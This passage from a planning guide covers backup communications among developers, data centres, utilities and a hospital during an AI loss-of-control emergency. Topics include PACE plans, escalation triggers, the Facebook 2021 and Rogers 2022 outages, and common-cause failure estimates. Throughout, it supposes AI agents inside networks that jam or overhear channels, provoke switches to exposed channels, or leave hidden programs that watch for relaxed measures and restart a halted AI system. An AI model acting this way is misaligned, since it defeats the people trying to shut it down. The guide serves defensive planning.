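| The same, with messages cut to 90 seconds | 33 | 49.5 |
| Two reports each, one order read to everybody | 23 | 46 |
| One report and a separate order for each | 22 | 44 |
| One report each, one order read to everybody | 12 | 24 |
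| The original traffic on two circuits | 21 and 12 | 42 and 24 |

Reading one combined order to everyone saves the most time for the least effort, since they are all listening anyway. Eleven acknowledgements of ten seconds each add about two minutes. The disadvantage is that the hospital hears what the desk tells the data centres, and so does anyone who has got hold of one of the radios.

With two circuits, the developers, data centres and telecom operators use one and the other four organisations use the second. The desk then needs a second operator, and the grid control centre has to listen to both circuits. If both run through the same relay station, they can also fail together.

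Urgent messages should go first under any arrangement. An urgent message then waits at most two minutes for the message in progress to finish, unless another urgent message is ahead of it. This cuts the time needed to send the order to stop an AI system and receive confirmation to eight minutes, even on a busy circuit.

### PACE plans

A *PACE plan* lists four ways to communicate, in the order people should try them: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. Domestic Preparedness gives the example of a team that uses its everyday radios, then a different radio system, then satellite phones, then a runner.

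CISA's *Leveraging the PACE Plan into the Emergency Communications Ecosystem* (2023), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, sets five tests for a plan:

- It is *feasible* if both the senders and the receivers have enough working equipment and trained users at every level.
- It is *acceptable* if setting up a backup does not get in the way of the emergency work.
- It is *suitable* if each backup can carry the traffic people need to send. The single voice circuit above fails this test at 33 messages an hour.
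- It is *distinguishable* if no backup relies on something that has already failed.
- It is *complete* if it covers every means of communication and states when to move to the next.

Planners often fail the fourth test. CISA's example is a plan that lists email, Facebook and text messages as three levels, although all of them depend on one device and one mobile data connection. A water utility could do even worse by listing email, a chat app, video calls and internet telephony, all over the same telecom operator. Four independent channels that were each down a tenth of the time would all be down together one time in 10,000, but if all four ran over a single network that was down a tenth of the time, they would all be down together at least a tenth of the time.

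Each step down the plan also makes communication slower. CISA notes that messages have to become shorter and more formal, because a question about an unclear one can cost hours, and it recommends fixed forms. Specialist operators may have to travel in if nobody is on duty at night. The planner should therefore compare every level with the delays on the coordination list. For the link between the desk and a data centre, with invented times, the result might be:

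| Level | Means | Order and confirmation take | Decisions it is too slow for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Video call or mobile phone | 2 minutes | None |
| Alternate | Satellite phone | 5 minutes | None |
| Contingency | Shared radio circuit, urgent messages first | 8 minutes | None, but with little to spare |
| Emergency | Courier, 90 minutes each way | 3 hours | Stopping an AI system, disconnecting a data centre |

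If a courier is the only channel left, staff at the data centre have to make the decisions in the last column instead of the desk, under authority the desk gave them earlier. A courier would also miss the one-hour limit for a public announcement, so the broadcaster should keep a prepared text on hand. CISA accepts that some organisations cannot afford four levels and may have to plan for no communication at all at the emergency level. Those organisations need to decide in advance how to handle anything urgent.

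CISA's version of a PACE plan moves to the next channel when the current one fails. This suits an outage but not interception, and the next channel may be compromised too. Planners usually order the channels by convenience, so after an intrusion people should skip to the first one that the suspected intruder can't reach, even if that means going straight from email to radio.

### Deciding to leave a network that still works

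Staff are reluctant to stop using a service that seems to work. The Local Government Association, which represents councils in England, warns that email and phone systems may look unaffected after an attack even though intruders have access to the accounts. According to Professional Security's *Cyber advisory on uncovering and remediating breaches*, allied cyber agencies list discussing the response over the affected network among common mistakes. Britain's NCSC (2018) tells victims not to use a compromised network even to report the incident.

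There is no agreed trigger for responding to an AI emergency. A RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. It also found that AI companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate. The study recommends that developers write escalation protocols and practise them regularly. Until governments and companies agree on triggers, the twelve organisations have to write their own.

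The desk could tie its own steps to the graded warning levels in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*. At Level 3, several incidents show a consistent pattern across different uses of AI. Signs of Level 4 include widespread incidents, measurable harm and evidence that systems are concealing what they do. At Level 5, control has fundamentally broken down and corrective measures do not work. But the scale describes AI systems in general, so the desk could not use it to determine whether the hospital's mail server is compromised.

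Local triggers have to be things a duty officer can actually observe. For example:

- Two organisations stop answering on the primary network for ten minutes.
- Someone says, over another channel, that they never sent a message that came from their account.
- An administrator finds a mail-forwarding rule that nobody admits to creating.
- A telecom operator cannot account for changes to its own equipment.
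- A developer reports that it has lost control of a system, or that someone or something has copied out a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The last trigger should need no further proof. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* lists both events among the few that should cause immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm, because the time to intervene is short and nobody can see the whole risk. That proposal concerns countries alerting each other, but the reasoning applies just as well to a dozen organisations. None of the triggers requires knowing who is behind the attack, which took a week to work out in RAND's exercise.

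Changing channels does not have to be all or nothing. The twelve could do it in stages, with each stage needing more evidence and a more senior person:

| Stage | What people do | Evidence needed | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the fallback channel | Switch on, listen and answer a roll call; carry on using the primary network | One trigger at one organisation | Any duty officer |
| Move the decisions | Send plans, orders and names only over the fallback channel | The same trigger or another at a second organisation, or a developer's report of lost control or copied weights | The desk's duty officer |
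| Leave the primary network | Stop using it altogether | Forged orders, or an intruder inside a telecom operator | Head of the desk or a named deputy |

Gruetzemacher proposes the same principle for containing an AI system, with each harsher measure needing approval at a higher level. Changing channels is far less disruptive than shutting down a cloud region, so officials below ministerial level can approve even the last stage.

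Nelson and colleagues recommend that an organisation's policy state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and that everyone with a task in an incident have the authority to carry it out. CSF Tools' *SC-47*, which reprints a measure from NIST's catalogue of security controls, adds that organisations should designate alternative decision makers and set limits on what they may do. A deputy who has the head's telephone but isn't sure of having the head's powers will probably delay acting while trying to find the head.

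### When nobody answers

Silence can mean that the desk has nothing to say, that the radio is broken, or that someone is jamming it. With a regular roll call, people know when to suspect a failure. If the desk calls the roll every hour and stations act after two missed calls, they will notice a failure after one to two hours, which is too slow for a ten-minute decision. Calling the roll every fifteen minutes cuts this to 15 to 30 minutes. If each roll call lasts two minutes, this takes eight minutes an hour, and the lightest arrangement in the traffic table leaves plenty of room for it.

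After the second missed call, each station should try the next channel on its PACE plan. The grid control centre takes over as hub and relays messages, but the desk's powers pass to the named deputy. If orders are numbered, a station that receives order 14 after order 11 knows it has missed two. When the desk comes back, it should wait for a formal handover before resuming as hub, or two hubs may issue different orders.

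It is harder to decide what the organisations should do with their own systems while they hear nothing. Gruetzemacher's rule for damaged circuit breakers, disconnection by default, would be dangerous if all twelve organisations followed it, because a broken aerial could then stop the water supply. It makes more sense to base each organisation's instructions on who would gain from the silence. If a data centre keeps running suspect AI systems until someone orders it to stop, the agents only have to block the order. If its standing instruction is to stop those systems after 30 minutes without contact, they gain much less by jamming the channel. The hospital, the water utility and the grid control centre should instead be instructed to keep working, by hand if necessary.

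Under a stop-on-silence rule, a human attacker who only wants to do damage could shut down a data centre by jamming a radio for half an hour. The rule should therefore cover only the systems already under suspicion, and take effect only after the fallback channel has opened. Staff should also reduce the electrical load in steps if they can't reach the grid control centre.

### False alarms and provoked moves

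Switching channels unnecessarily wastes time, and doing it several times teaches people to ignore the next switch. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed 130 works and found no common, usable definition of loss of control. They worry that the lack of one encourages "crying wolf" over events that fall well short of loss of control.

Switching channels on partial evidence is usually better than waiting for certainty. If C is the disruption from moving, L is the harm from staying on a compromised network, and p is the probability that the network is compromised, then moving is better when p × L > C, or p > C/L. For example, if a day on the radio would lose the twelve organisations 200 hours of work, and an intruder reading their plans would do harm equivalent to 4,000 hours, moving is better once p passes 5 per cent. Nobody can measure L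 precisely, but even a rough estimate can show that the move may need little evidence.

The stages also limit the effects of false alarms. If a duty officer at each of the twelve organisations wrongly raises the alarm once every two years, the fallback channel opens unnecessarily six times a year. That is tolerable, and it gives the operators some practice. If a second organisation wrongly confirms one in ten of these alarms, decisions move to the fallback channel unnecessarily about once every 20 months. Nelson and colleagues likewise advise taking known false positives into account before declaring an incident.

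An intruder may also want people to switch channels. Suppose the agents cannot read the responders' encrypted messaging app but can listen to ordinary mobile calls. They could flood the app with traffic until everyone gives up and makes phone calls instead, or send a forged order to do so. The failure would look like an ordinary outage, and people who followed a PACE plan mechanically would move to the channel the agents had chosen.

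The plan can state what people may say on each channel as well as when to use it. On an exposed channel, they might say only "go to the radio room" and leave plans and names for later. An order to switch channels should require proof of identity, like any other order. It is also suspicious if only the most secure channel fails.

The intruder may notice the move too. Nelson and colleagues describe a trade-off between restoring systems quickly and watching the attacker for longer, and warn that deliberate delay can let an attacker get further in. Staff can compromise by keeping routine messages, such as lunch orders and meeting reminders, on the primary network while sending decisions by radio. This hides the change for a while, though probably not for long from agents that can read everybody's mail and notice that some messages are missing.

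### Going back to the primary network

People will want to go back early, because the fallback channel is slow and tiring. According to Nelson and colleagues, recovery from an incident now often takes weeks or months, so the desk needs enough operators for several shifts and a written standard for going back. Their recommendations supply most of the checks:

- Engineers examine backups and other restoration material for signs of compromise before using them.
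- They fix the cause of the intrusion before anyone relies on the restored system.
- They confirm that essential services have come back in the right order, and keep monitoring them.
- Someone declares the recovery over on the basis of criteria, and the organisation writes down what happened.

Nelson and colleagues think the hardware of every compromised system may need replacing when the intruder is highly sophisticated and their methods are only partly known.

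The fallback channel can help with the checking, and MITRE advises industrial operators to use an out-of-band channel to validate data from the primary one. The twelve could send test messages by email and compare them over the radio. If an intruder alters one message in a hundred at random, there is about a 5 per cent chance that 300 test messages will all match anyway. Reading out 300 full messages would take ten hours, but reading out a short code calculated from each one would take about 50 minutes, at ten seconds per code. The codes are reliable only if the computers that calculate them have never been on the suspect network.

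This test would miss an intruder who only reads messages or alters only important orders. To judge whether messages are still being intercepted, responders have to rely on rebuilt systems, new passwords and an explanation of how the intruder got in. Engineers can use an instrument to check when to join grid islands, but responders have no equivalent for deciding when to return to email. Someone has to make that judgement, preferably someone other than the person most eager to get email back.

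Gruetzemacher suggests running restored systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until people have verified that the threat is gone. Communications can return in a similar way, with routine messages moving back first while orders stay on the fallback channel. If nothing suspicious happens for, say, two weeks, orders can move back too. Some operators should keep listening on the radio for a while after that.

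An intruder could forge an "all clear", so the order to return should go out over the fallback channel, with the approval of two officials. Gruetzemacher also describes how an AI system might leave a hidden program on people's devices to monitor the news and their messages for signs that the authorities were relaxing their measures, then restart the AI system. If the desk announces by email on Monday that everyone will be back online on Friday, such a program could detect the plan four days before the return.

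## Tracing the dependencies that two channels share

It is hard to tell from the equipment whether the backups in a PACE plan are independent of each other. A telephone and a radio may draw power from the same socket, take their settings from the same server or depend on the same technician. A *shared dependency* is a component, supplier, account or person whose failure would disable both channels at once, and the people using the channels usually can't see it.

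### Following a channel back, layer by layer

To find shared dependencies, a planner takes each channel in turn and works through eight layers, from the electricity supply to the staff.

| Layer | Question to ask | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | What keeps both ends, and every relay between them, running, and for how long? | A timed run with the mains off |
| Bearer (the cable, satellite link or radio path) | By what physical route does the message travel, and who owns it? | Route maps from the owner of the cable or mast |
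| Switching equipment | Which exchange, core network or server has to handle the message? | A network diagram, and a call with the primary network disconnected |
| Login and identity service | Does anyone have to sign in, and which system checks the password? | A sign-in on a freshly restarted device with the usual identity service blocked |
| Contact directory | Where do the numbers or addresses come from? | A call by someone holding only a paper list |
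| Device and its updates | Who can change the software on the device from a distance? | Device-management settings and the update log |
| Remote administration | Who can reconfigure or switch off the channel, and over which network? | The list of administrator accounts, and a repair without the primary network |
| Staff | Who can run and mend the channel, and how do they learn that someone needs them? | The rota, and an unannounced call-out over the fallback channel |

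The planner should record each dependency by its proper name, because "satellite" is too vague to compare with the other channel's list. For a satellite link, the planner writes down the satellite operator, the ground station and the firm that sends the bill, then asks what each of those relies on. The planner stops on reaching something the organisation owns and can run by itself, or a name already on the other channel's list. A supplier's assurance that its service is independent is weak evidence, because a telecom company may lease its line from the competitor that carries the other channel, and its sales staff may not know.

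Similar components also belong on the list of shared dependencies, even when each channel has its own. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats components as likely to fail together if they are similar in ways such as mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Two radio networks with no parts in common could still fail on the same day if their base stations came from one manufacturer and had the same software flaw.

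A county emergency office might keep a satellite phone in case its internet telephones fail. The satellite phone charges from the office mains, and its list of numbers is on the shared drive. The office manages the subscription through a website that sends password resets to office email, so an intruder in the email could suspend the phone's service. If the hospital answers on an ordinary number, the call leaves the satellite system at a ground station and finishes over the public telephone network. The two channels therefore share four dependencies: power, directory, administration and switching. A spare battery, a printed list and a separate email account for the subscription would remove the first three cheaply. Removing the fourth would require a satellite phone at the hospital too. A planner who traced only the office's end would miss that dependency.

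### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's services went offline worldwide, and its engineers lost the tools they needed to restore them. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that, during routine maintenance, someone had issued a command meant to assess the capacity of its backbone, the private fibre network between its data centres. The command cut every connection in the backbone. A checking tool should have stopped it but had a bug.

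A second failure followed from the first. Facebook's smaller sites answer queries to the domain name system (DNS), which turns a web address into the number of a machine. Engineers had set the DNS servers to stop announcing themselves to the internet whenever they lost contact with the data centres, on the assumption that a server that lost contact had a bad connection. When the backbone went down, all the servers lost contact at once, so nobody could find them even though they were still running. Disconnection by default, which Gruetzemacher proposes for AI circuit breakers, spread the fault in this case.

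Engineers could not reach the data centres in the normal way, and the loss of DNS broke many of their diagnostic tools. Facebook said, "Our primary and out-of-band network access was down". The company sent people to the buildings, but strict physical security slowed them down, and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that staff elsewhere had lost email and internal messaging, and that their door badges had stopped working.

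The clearest shared layers are the bearer, because the backbone carried the traffic, and the contact directory, because the tools used DNS to find each machine. The badges suggest that the identity layer was also involved. The path that engineers had labelled out-of-band was not independent of the main network. Facebook did not explain why it failed, but it may have used the backbone, needed DNS to find its targets, or both.

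Facebook ran regular "storm" drills in which it took a whole data centre or region offline. These drills helped staff restore the load gradually, but none had simulated the loss of the backbone.

### Rogers, July 2022

On 8 July 2022, staff at the Canadian telecom company Rogers deleted a filter from some of its routers during an upgrade. Those routers sent the network's core routers more routing information than they could process, and the core crashed. Mobile and fixed-line services both ran through that core. More than 12 million customers lost service, most of them for nearly a day.

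Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent study for the Canadian regulator, shows how slowly the responders got organised:

| Time after the change | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | The flood of routing data has overwhelmed the core routers |
| 47 minutes | The incident manager starts a conference call |
| 1 hour 17 minutes | Rogers' technology chief contacts his counterparts at Bell and TELUS, and warns them of possible cyber attacks |
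| 2 hours 7 minutes | Staff reach the network operations centre |
| 3 hours 56 minutes | Rogers notifies the companies that run the emergency number |
| Close to 5 hours | Rogers sends other carriers' SIM cards to its remote sites |
| About 14 hours | Engineers identify the cause |

The shared layer was the core's switching equipment. It carried customers' calls and the staff's own mobile phone and internet connections. Despite its name, the *management network*, which engineers use to reach routers and repair them, also ran through the core. The operations centre had no backup connection from another company. Engineers couldn't read the failed routers' error logs, and because Rogers had made several changes that night, they first suspected the wrong change.

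Xona Partners judged that the shortage of other ways to communicate slowed the response, but did not estimate by how many hours. The missing logs and the wrong first guess would have delayed the response even if the telephones had worked perfectly.

Customers' phones had a related problem, which shows that a partly failed channel can keep people from reaching a working one. The radio masts were still working, so many phones stayed attached to Rogers and did not switch to another carrier for emergency calls.

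Rogers's drills before the outage had not revealed that it lacked spare SIM cards and a backup link. Its software had also lowered the risk rating to "low" for the change that caused the outage, because earlier phases of the upgrade had gone well. A planner makes a similar mistake by trusting a fallback channel because it has worked in every small outage so far.

Afterwards, Rogers built a physically separate management network, bought connections from other providers and gave everyone on its incident teams SIM cards from those providers. In July 2024, the CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) recorded that Rogers had confirmed carrying out all the measures.

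Rogers also decided to give its mobile and fixed networks separate cores, at a cost of 261 million Canadian dollars. Xona Partners point out that the two cores could still fail together if engineers upgraded both at the same time with the same effects. Rogers was considering whether each core could back up the other, which would help in many outages but could also give a fault or an intruder a route between them.

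### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose each of two channels is down 5 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05), or about 22 hours a year.

The NRC's handbook on analysing plant failures includes a simple correction called the *beta factor model*. It divides each component's failures into those that happen alone and those in which a common cause takes out the whole group. If q is the share of time each channel is down, and β is the fraction of that from common causes, then both are down for roughly

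β × q + ((1 − β) × q)²

With a β of one fifth, this gives 0.01 + 0.0016, or 1.16 per cent. The two channels are now down together for more than four days a year. Nearly all of that comes from the first term, which extra channels do nothing to reduce if they have the same weakness:

| Failures with a common cause | Two channels down together | Three channels down together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.0125% |
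| One tenth | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| One fifth | 1.16% | 1.01% |
| Half | 2.56% | 2.50% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

When the common-cause fraction is one fifth, buying a third channel of the same sort cuts joint downtime by about an eighth. Halving the fraction cuts it by about two fifths, and may cost no more than printing a phone list.

One fifth is only an illustration, and real values vary a lot. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 1.1 per cent of failures in one class of motor-driven pumps at US nuclear plants involve two pumps at once. The figure rises to 3.5 per cent when the cause is environmental, such as heat or debris. Nuclear engineers take great care to keep such pumps separate, which an office has probably not done with its two telephones. Even for the plants, estimates are getting harder to make,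 because the number of recorded common-cause events fell from 164 in 1997–2001 to 13 in 2017–2020.

The NRC considers the beta factor model useful when data are scarce or a simple approach will do. It suits dependencies that a planner suspects but can't find. For dependencies the trace has found, it makes more sense to follow Ma and colleagues' advice on digital control systems and model them explicitly. If both channels need the same login server, the planner can use that server's downtime instead of guessing the beta factor.

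### Why an intruder makes the estimate too hopeful

These calculations treat failures as accidents. An intruder who wants to silence both channels will look for the shared login server and attack it, even if it rarely breaks down by itself, so its reliability record is almost no help to the planner. The intruder can also wait until the satellite phone is away for repair before cutting the primary network, so that both channels are down at once. Facebook's faulty checking tool offered the same kind of target as the shared login server. Johnny Young, a security expert formerly at IBM, told Communications of the ACM that it was alarming for the tool to be a possible single point of failure.

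The same intruder can break into two channels even if they have nothing else in common. If half of all intruders are amateurs, who get into any given channel 2 per cent of the time, and half are experts, who succeed 60 per cent of the time, then the average channel is breached in 31 per cent of attacks. Multiplying 31 per cent by itself would put the chance of both being breached at under 10 per cent, but the true figure is 18 per cent, because an intruder who has broken into the first channel is probably an expert.

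Downtime also does not measure interception or forgery. The percentages are a fair guide to the risk from storms and engineers' mistakes, but they are best read as a lower limit on the risk from an intelligent adversary.

### Where AI systems enter

An AI system can sit at almost any of the eight layers, and a network diagram that predates it won't show it.

The most familiar examples are assistants that summarise mail and take notes in meetings. They need access to the messages and often work with the user's permissions, which places them at the login and device layers. If responders discuss their fallback plan in a video meeting with an AI note-taker, the radio frequencies and operators' names end up in a transcript on the primary network.

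Any office may already be using such tools. About three quarters of financial firms already used AI, according to a survey that British financial regulators published in November 2024, cited in *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026). That figure covers every use of AI in one sector, so it only roughly indicates how many firms let an assistant read their mail. Official lists can also miss many tools. *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes staff using unapproved AI tools for troubleshooting and incident analysis. Better evidence comes from the office's own list of applications with permission to open mailboxes or join meetings, and from a frank conversation with the people who work there.

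Telecom networks are better documented, although the surveys disagree. The industry association TM Forum rates networks from Level 0, where people do everything by hand, to Level 5, where the network runs itself. It considers Level 4, which is highly autonomous, out of reach without AI agents. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports that TM Forum's survey of 125 people at 80 companies found 21 per cent operating at Level 3 or above, up from 19 per cent a year earlier. TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* reports that almost a third had introduced generative AI into network operations, but most were still planning to.

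NVIDIA's *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom* puts 88 per cent of organisations between Levels 1 and 3. It had 1,038 respondents in late 2025, but NVIDIA sells the chips that AI runs on. A study by the consultancy Accenture, which Fierce Network also cites, found 79 per cent of telecom companies at Level 0 or 1. The average of 1.9 in IBM Institute for Business Value's *navigating autonomous networks* is hard to reconcile with Accenture's figure, since even with 79 per cent at Level 1 and the rest at Level 5, the average would be only 1.84. The samples differ, and TM Forum itself has found its assessment tool too subjective. Still, full autonomy seems to be rare, and AI already seems to help run a large minority of networks.

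During a winter storm in January 2026, T-Mobile's automated network made about 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep customers connected. This helps in an outage, but it also means that software can reconfigure the masts faster than any engineer could check the changes. In the trace, such a system counts as an administrator, so the planner needs to know what it can change, who supplies it, and whether staff can still run the network with it switched off.

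Two carriers with different cables and masts may buy that system from the same supplier, or from two suppliers that rely on the same underlying AI model. Shelby argues that individual firms can't see such concentration from their own position. Thapa and colleagues similarly argue that a compromise in the AI supply chain, which includes cloud providers and update channels, can affect organisations that are otherwise unconnected.

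Two channels can also share a dependency through AI-written code. Two radio makers who use the same model to write their software could introduce the same flaw, and an intruder who controlled the model could plant one in both. The buyer can't tell from general figures on AI-written code whether this applies to a particular handset, and so has to ask each maker which model it uses, who reviews the code, and whether the owner can refuse an update. If a maker can't answer, the planner should mark the software layer as shared.

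AI systems can also fail in a way that a PACE plan doesn't catch. Shelby describes "silent degradation", in which a model keeps answering promptly while its answers get worse. A mail filter that began to bury one urgent message in twenty would still pass a monitor that only checks whether the service is up, so nobody would move to the next channel.

### Grading independence

Two channels can rarely be made completely independent. If the same duty officer uses both, for example, they both depend on her. Grading a pair of channels by the worst dependency they share is more practical. The scale below is a proposal that no organisation has tried in a real incident.

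| Grade | What the two channels share | What the fallback should survive | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Something that stops or exposes both at once | A fault in a single app | Email and chat on one laptop |
| 1 | A login, directory, administrator or source of updates, though the bearers and switching equipment are separate | A cut cable or a failed carrier | Office telephones and mobiles under one administrator account |
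| 2 | Only support that the intruder can't reach, such as building power or staff | An intrusion into the primary network, while batteries and people last | Handheld radios that charge from the office mains |
| 3 | Nothing that the trace could find, at either end | An intrusion and a long outage, up to the length of the trial | Radios with their own generator, paper lists and a separate crew |

To assign a grade, the planner:

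1. Writes down which intruder the fallback has to withstand, and for how many hours or days.
2. Fills in all eight layers for both channels, at both ends.
3. Counts a layer as shared if there is no evidence either way.
4. Gives the pair the lowest grade that any layer earns.
5. Awards Grade 3 only after a trial in which staff switch off the primary network and use the fallback for the whole period.

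The first step can change the result. Against a crash in Rogers' core, a SIM card from another carrier would probably earn Grade 2. Against AI agents inside several telecom companies, the same card is Grade 0, because the agents could cut or overhear both networks. Facebook's out-of-band access would have been Grade 0 against the loss of the backbone, and step 5 might have revealed that beforehand.

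Shelby sorts AI dependencies by how critical they are and how easily a firm could replace them. The same order is sensible for repairs, so a shared login server that nobody can work around would be fixed before a shared brand of battery. Some sharing is worth keeping. Xona Partners warn that separate networks cost more and are harder to manage, and a fallback that nobody has time to maintain may be less dependable than one with a known weakness.

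Most staff can manage with Grade 1 for everyday outages. An organisation that expects an intruder needs Grade 2 for any channel that carries plans or orders. Grade 3 is realistic for perhaps a handful of people, and they should be the ones who would have to give or carry out an order to stop an AI system.

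## Choosing the channels: telephone, satellite, radio, mesh and courier

A channel is easier to trust when few companies and computers stand between the people using it. A letter sent by courier depends on very few of them and a video call depends on many, but a courier is far too slow to carry an order to stop an AI system. Planners therefore usually need two or three channels that fail for different reasons. The figures here are typical, and terrain, weather and equipment change them a lot.

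| Channel | Range | Capacity | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper telephone | Wherever the telephone network reaches; a few kilometres on a private wire | One conversation per line | Comes down the line from the exchange |
| Utility-owned fibre and telephones | The utility's territory, often hundreds of kilometres | Many calls at once, plus data | Batteries and generators at the utility's sites |
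| Satellite phone | Most of the world, outdoors | One call or slow data | Own battery, for several hours of talking |
| Short-wave (HF) radio | From the next town to another continent | One conversation or slow text per frequency | A large battery, for about a day |
| Local two-way radio | 1 to 5 km in a town, much more through a relay | One conversation per frequency | Own battery, for a working shift |
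| Low-power mesh radio | A few kilometres per hop | Short texts only | A small battery, for days |
| Courier | As far as the roads are open | Almost unlimited, one trip at a time | Fuel, or legs |
| Meeting in person | As far as people can travel | Whatever people can say | None |

The same channels differ just as much in what they depend on and how an intruder could get at them:

| Channel | Depends on | Encryption | How an intruder could reach it |
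|---|---|---|---|
| Copper telephone | The exchange and its computers | Lawful in most countries, but needs a special device at both ends | Exchange software |
| Utility-owned fibre and telephones | The utility's network managers and their software | Practical and lawful | The management system or an engineer's laptop |
| Satellite phone | Satellites, usually a ground station, and open sky | Practical with added equipment; some countries restrict the phones themselves | The operator's computers, jamming |
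| Short-wave (HF) radio | The upper atmosphere, a long aerial, a trained operator | Practical; lawful under some licences | Receivers on the internet, hijacked transmitters |
| Local two-way radio | Only the handsets, unless there is a relay | Easy on digital sets; lawful under most business licences | The relay, the computer that programs the sets, a nearby jammer |
| Low-power mesh radio | Enough other radios nearby, and often a phone as the screen | Built in; lawful on most unlicensed bands | The user's phone, other devices on the same band |
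| Courier | Roads and one person | A sealed letter or an encrypted disk | Tracking the courier's phone or car, infecting the disk |
| Meeting in person | A time and place agreed beforehand | Not needed | Phones in the room, cameras on the way |

AI agents inside a computer network can't interfere with a radio link unless they control a transmitter or receiver within range. This gives some protection, but many radios are now online. Some of these are *software-defined radios*, in which software sets the frequency and signal type, so an intruder can use them for purposes their owners never intended.

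### Copper wires and a utility's own network

An ordinary copper telephone works in a house with no electricity because the exchange powers it. AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network during the Cold War, built parts of it to survive a nuclear war. *Lessons from the Past* (Barnickel, 2026) lists atomic tests of outdoor telephone equipment in 1953 and of utilities in 1955. This doesn't protect calls from an intruder in the exchange, because the exchange's software can cut, record or divert any call. Many copper lines also join an internet-based network at the exchange, and telephone companies are closing their copper lines.

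A private wire avoids the telephone exchange. Two battery-powered field telephones joined by a pair of wires have no software to attack, so an intruder would have to send someone to the wire. This works well between two buildings on one site but is rarely practical between two towns.

Over longer distances, a grid company's own network may be the best wired option. Monken (2017) writes in *Interdependency effects on the electricity grid following a “Black Sky” hazard* that control centres can run on backup generators for three to five days, but that the commercial networks they rely on are less well equipped for a long blackout. A company that owns its network can put generators where it needs them. In the Iberian blackout, the transmission operators' voice systems kept working while others failed.

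These networks often include microwave radio links between fixed dishes. Utilities design them to be out of service for only five minutes a year, or in some cases 31 seconds, according to *Perspectives on Spectrum and Resilient Communication for the Grid* by Godfrey (2020) of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US non-profit. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, allowed unlicensed devices such as Wi-Fi routers to use the same band as these links. EPRI's field tests found that a device several kilometres in front of a dish could interfere with it if nothing blocked the path. The tests were about accidental interference, but an intruder who controlled the routers might cause it on purpose.

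High-voltage power lines can also carry messages. CISA (2021) announced a successful test of equipment, developed by the Crius Technology Group, that uses them as an alternative path for emergency communications.

A utility-owned network does not depend on the telephone companies, but it still depends on the utility, and in Ukraine the intruders were inside the power companies' own systems. The telephones therefore need administrator accounts separate from those for SCADA, and preferably separate equipment.

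### Satellite phones and EPRI's trials

Most satellite phone systems depend on equipment on the ground. The phone sends its signal straight to a satellite, but the call then comes down at a ground station, and the operator's computers control whether it is connected. An intruder in those computers can disable a phone remotely. In February 2022, attackers broke into a management network of the satellite company Viasat and disabled tens of thousands of customers' modems across Europe.

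An attacker can also disrupt the link by radio. The Washington Times' *NATSEC-TECH THURSDAY* (2026) reported in January that Iran was cutting people off from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, by broadcasting false GPS signals, and that SpaceX was working on countermeasures. Satellite systems may also become AI-mediated. Visner (2026) told a US House subcommittee that the new space economy would include AI agents that collect and analyse images in orbit.

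EPRI has studied which channels would work in a "black sky" event, a disaster that disrupts infrastructure over a large region for a month or more. The work began after a council of power company chiefs and federal officials asked what a utility would need if it lost both its main and backup control systems.

EPRI first compared the technologies on paper, using simulated hurricanes, earthquakes, cyber attacks and electromagnetic disturbances. EPRI Journal's *Illuminating a ‘Black Sky’* (2018) reports that the satellite phones most utilities keep would not work during a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploding far above the ground. The same phones could be well suited to natural disasters. EPRI predicted this from the technology's specifications and other characteristics rather than from tests.

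Wakefield, Sooter and colleagues (2025) warn in *Nationwide Resilient Communications System (NRCS) Kickoff Meeting* that many satellite phones depend on ground stations and commercial carriers, which EPRI assumes will be down in a black sky event. This weakness matters more against AI agents, because an intruder could bring down these stations and carriers without a nuclear weapon.

On 25 October 2019, EPRI tested several alternatives with the New York Power Authority, Southern Company and PJM, which runs the grid across a large part of the eastern United States. The aim was to connect control rooms up to 1,000 miles apart without relying on ground infrastructure between them. The line had to let people talk and listen at the same time and stay open without redialling, preferably with a delay of less than half a second.

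Mutualink's *Communications Systems for Black Sky Events* (2020) lists the five commercial products in the trial: one high-orbit satellite system, two low-orbit systems, short-wave radio, and Mutualink's own platform for joining them into a conference call. Wakefield and colleagues report these results:

- The high-orbit satellite link gave the three sites reliable voice communication. The signal went from one site's dish to the satellite and down to another site's dish, bypassing the operator's ground stations.
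- The low-orbit terminals needed a clear view of the sky down to the horizon in every direction.
- Short-wave radio connected individual sites and pairs of sites, but the automatic calling system failed to connect all three at once. Poor training on the radio consoles contributed to the failure.
- The platform successfully joined satellite phones, local radios and ordinary telephone lines.

Bypassing the ground stations also reduces delay. A satellite in high orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal travels 72,000 kilometres from dish to dish and takes 0.24 seconds. If it had to come down at a ground station and go up again, the journey would take 0.48 seconds and use almost the whole half-second.

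EPRI thinks the results would have been better if it had first tested the products together in a laboratory. The trial shows that the equipment can connect three control rooms, but the findings don't cover jamming or intruders. The satellite operator still controls the satellite, even when calls avoid its ground stations. The platform that joins the channels needs particular care, because it is a computer connected to all of them and could become the shared dependency that the planner was trying to remove.

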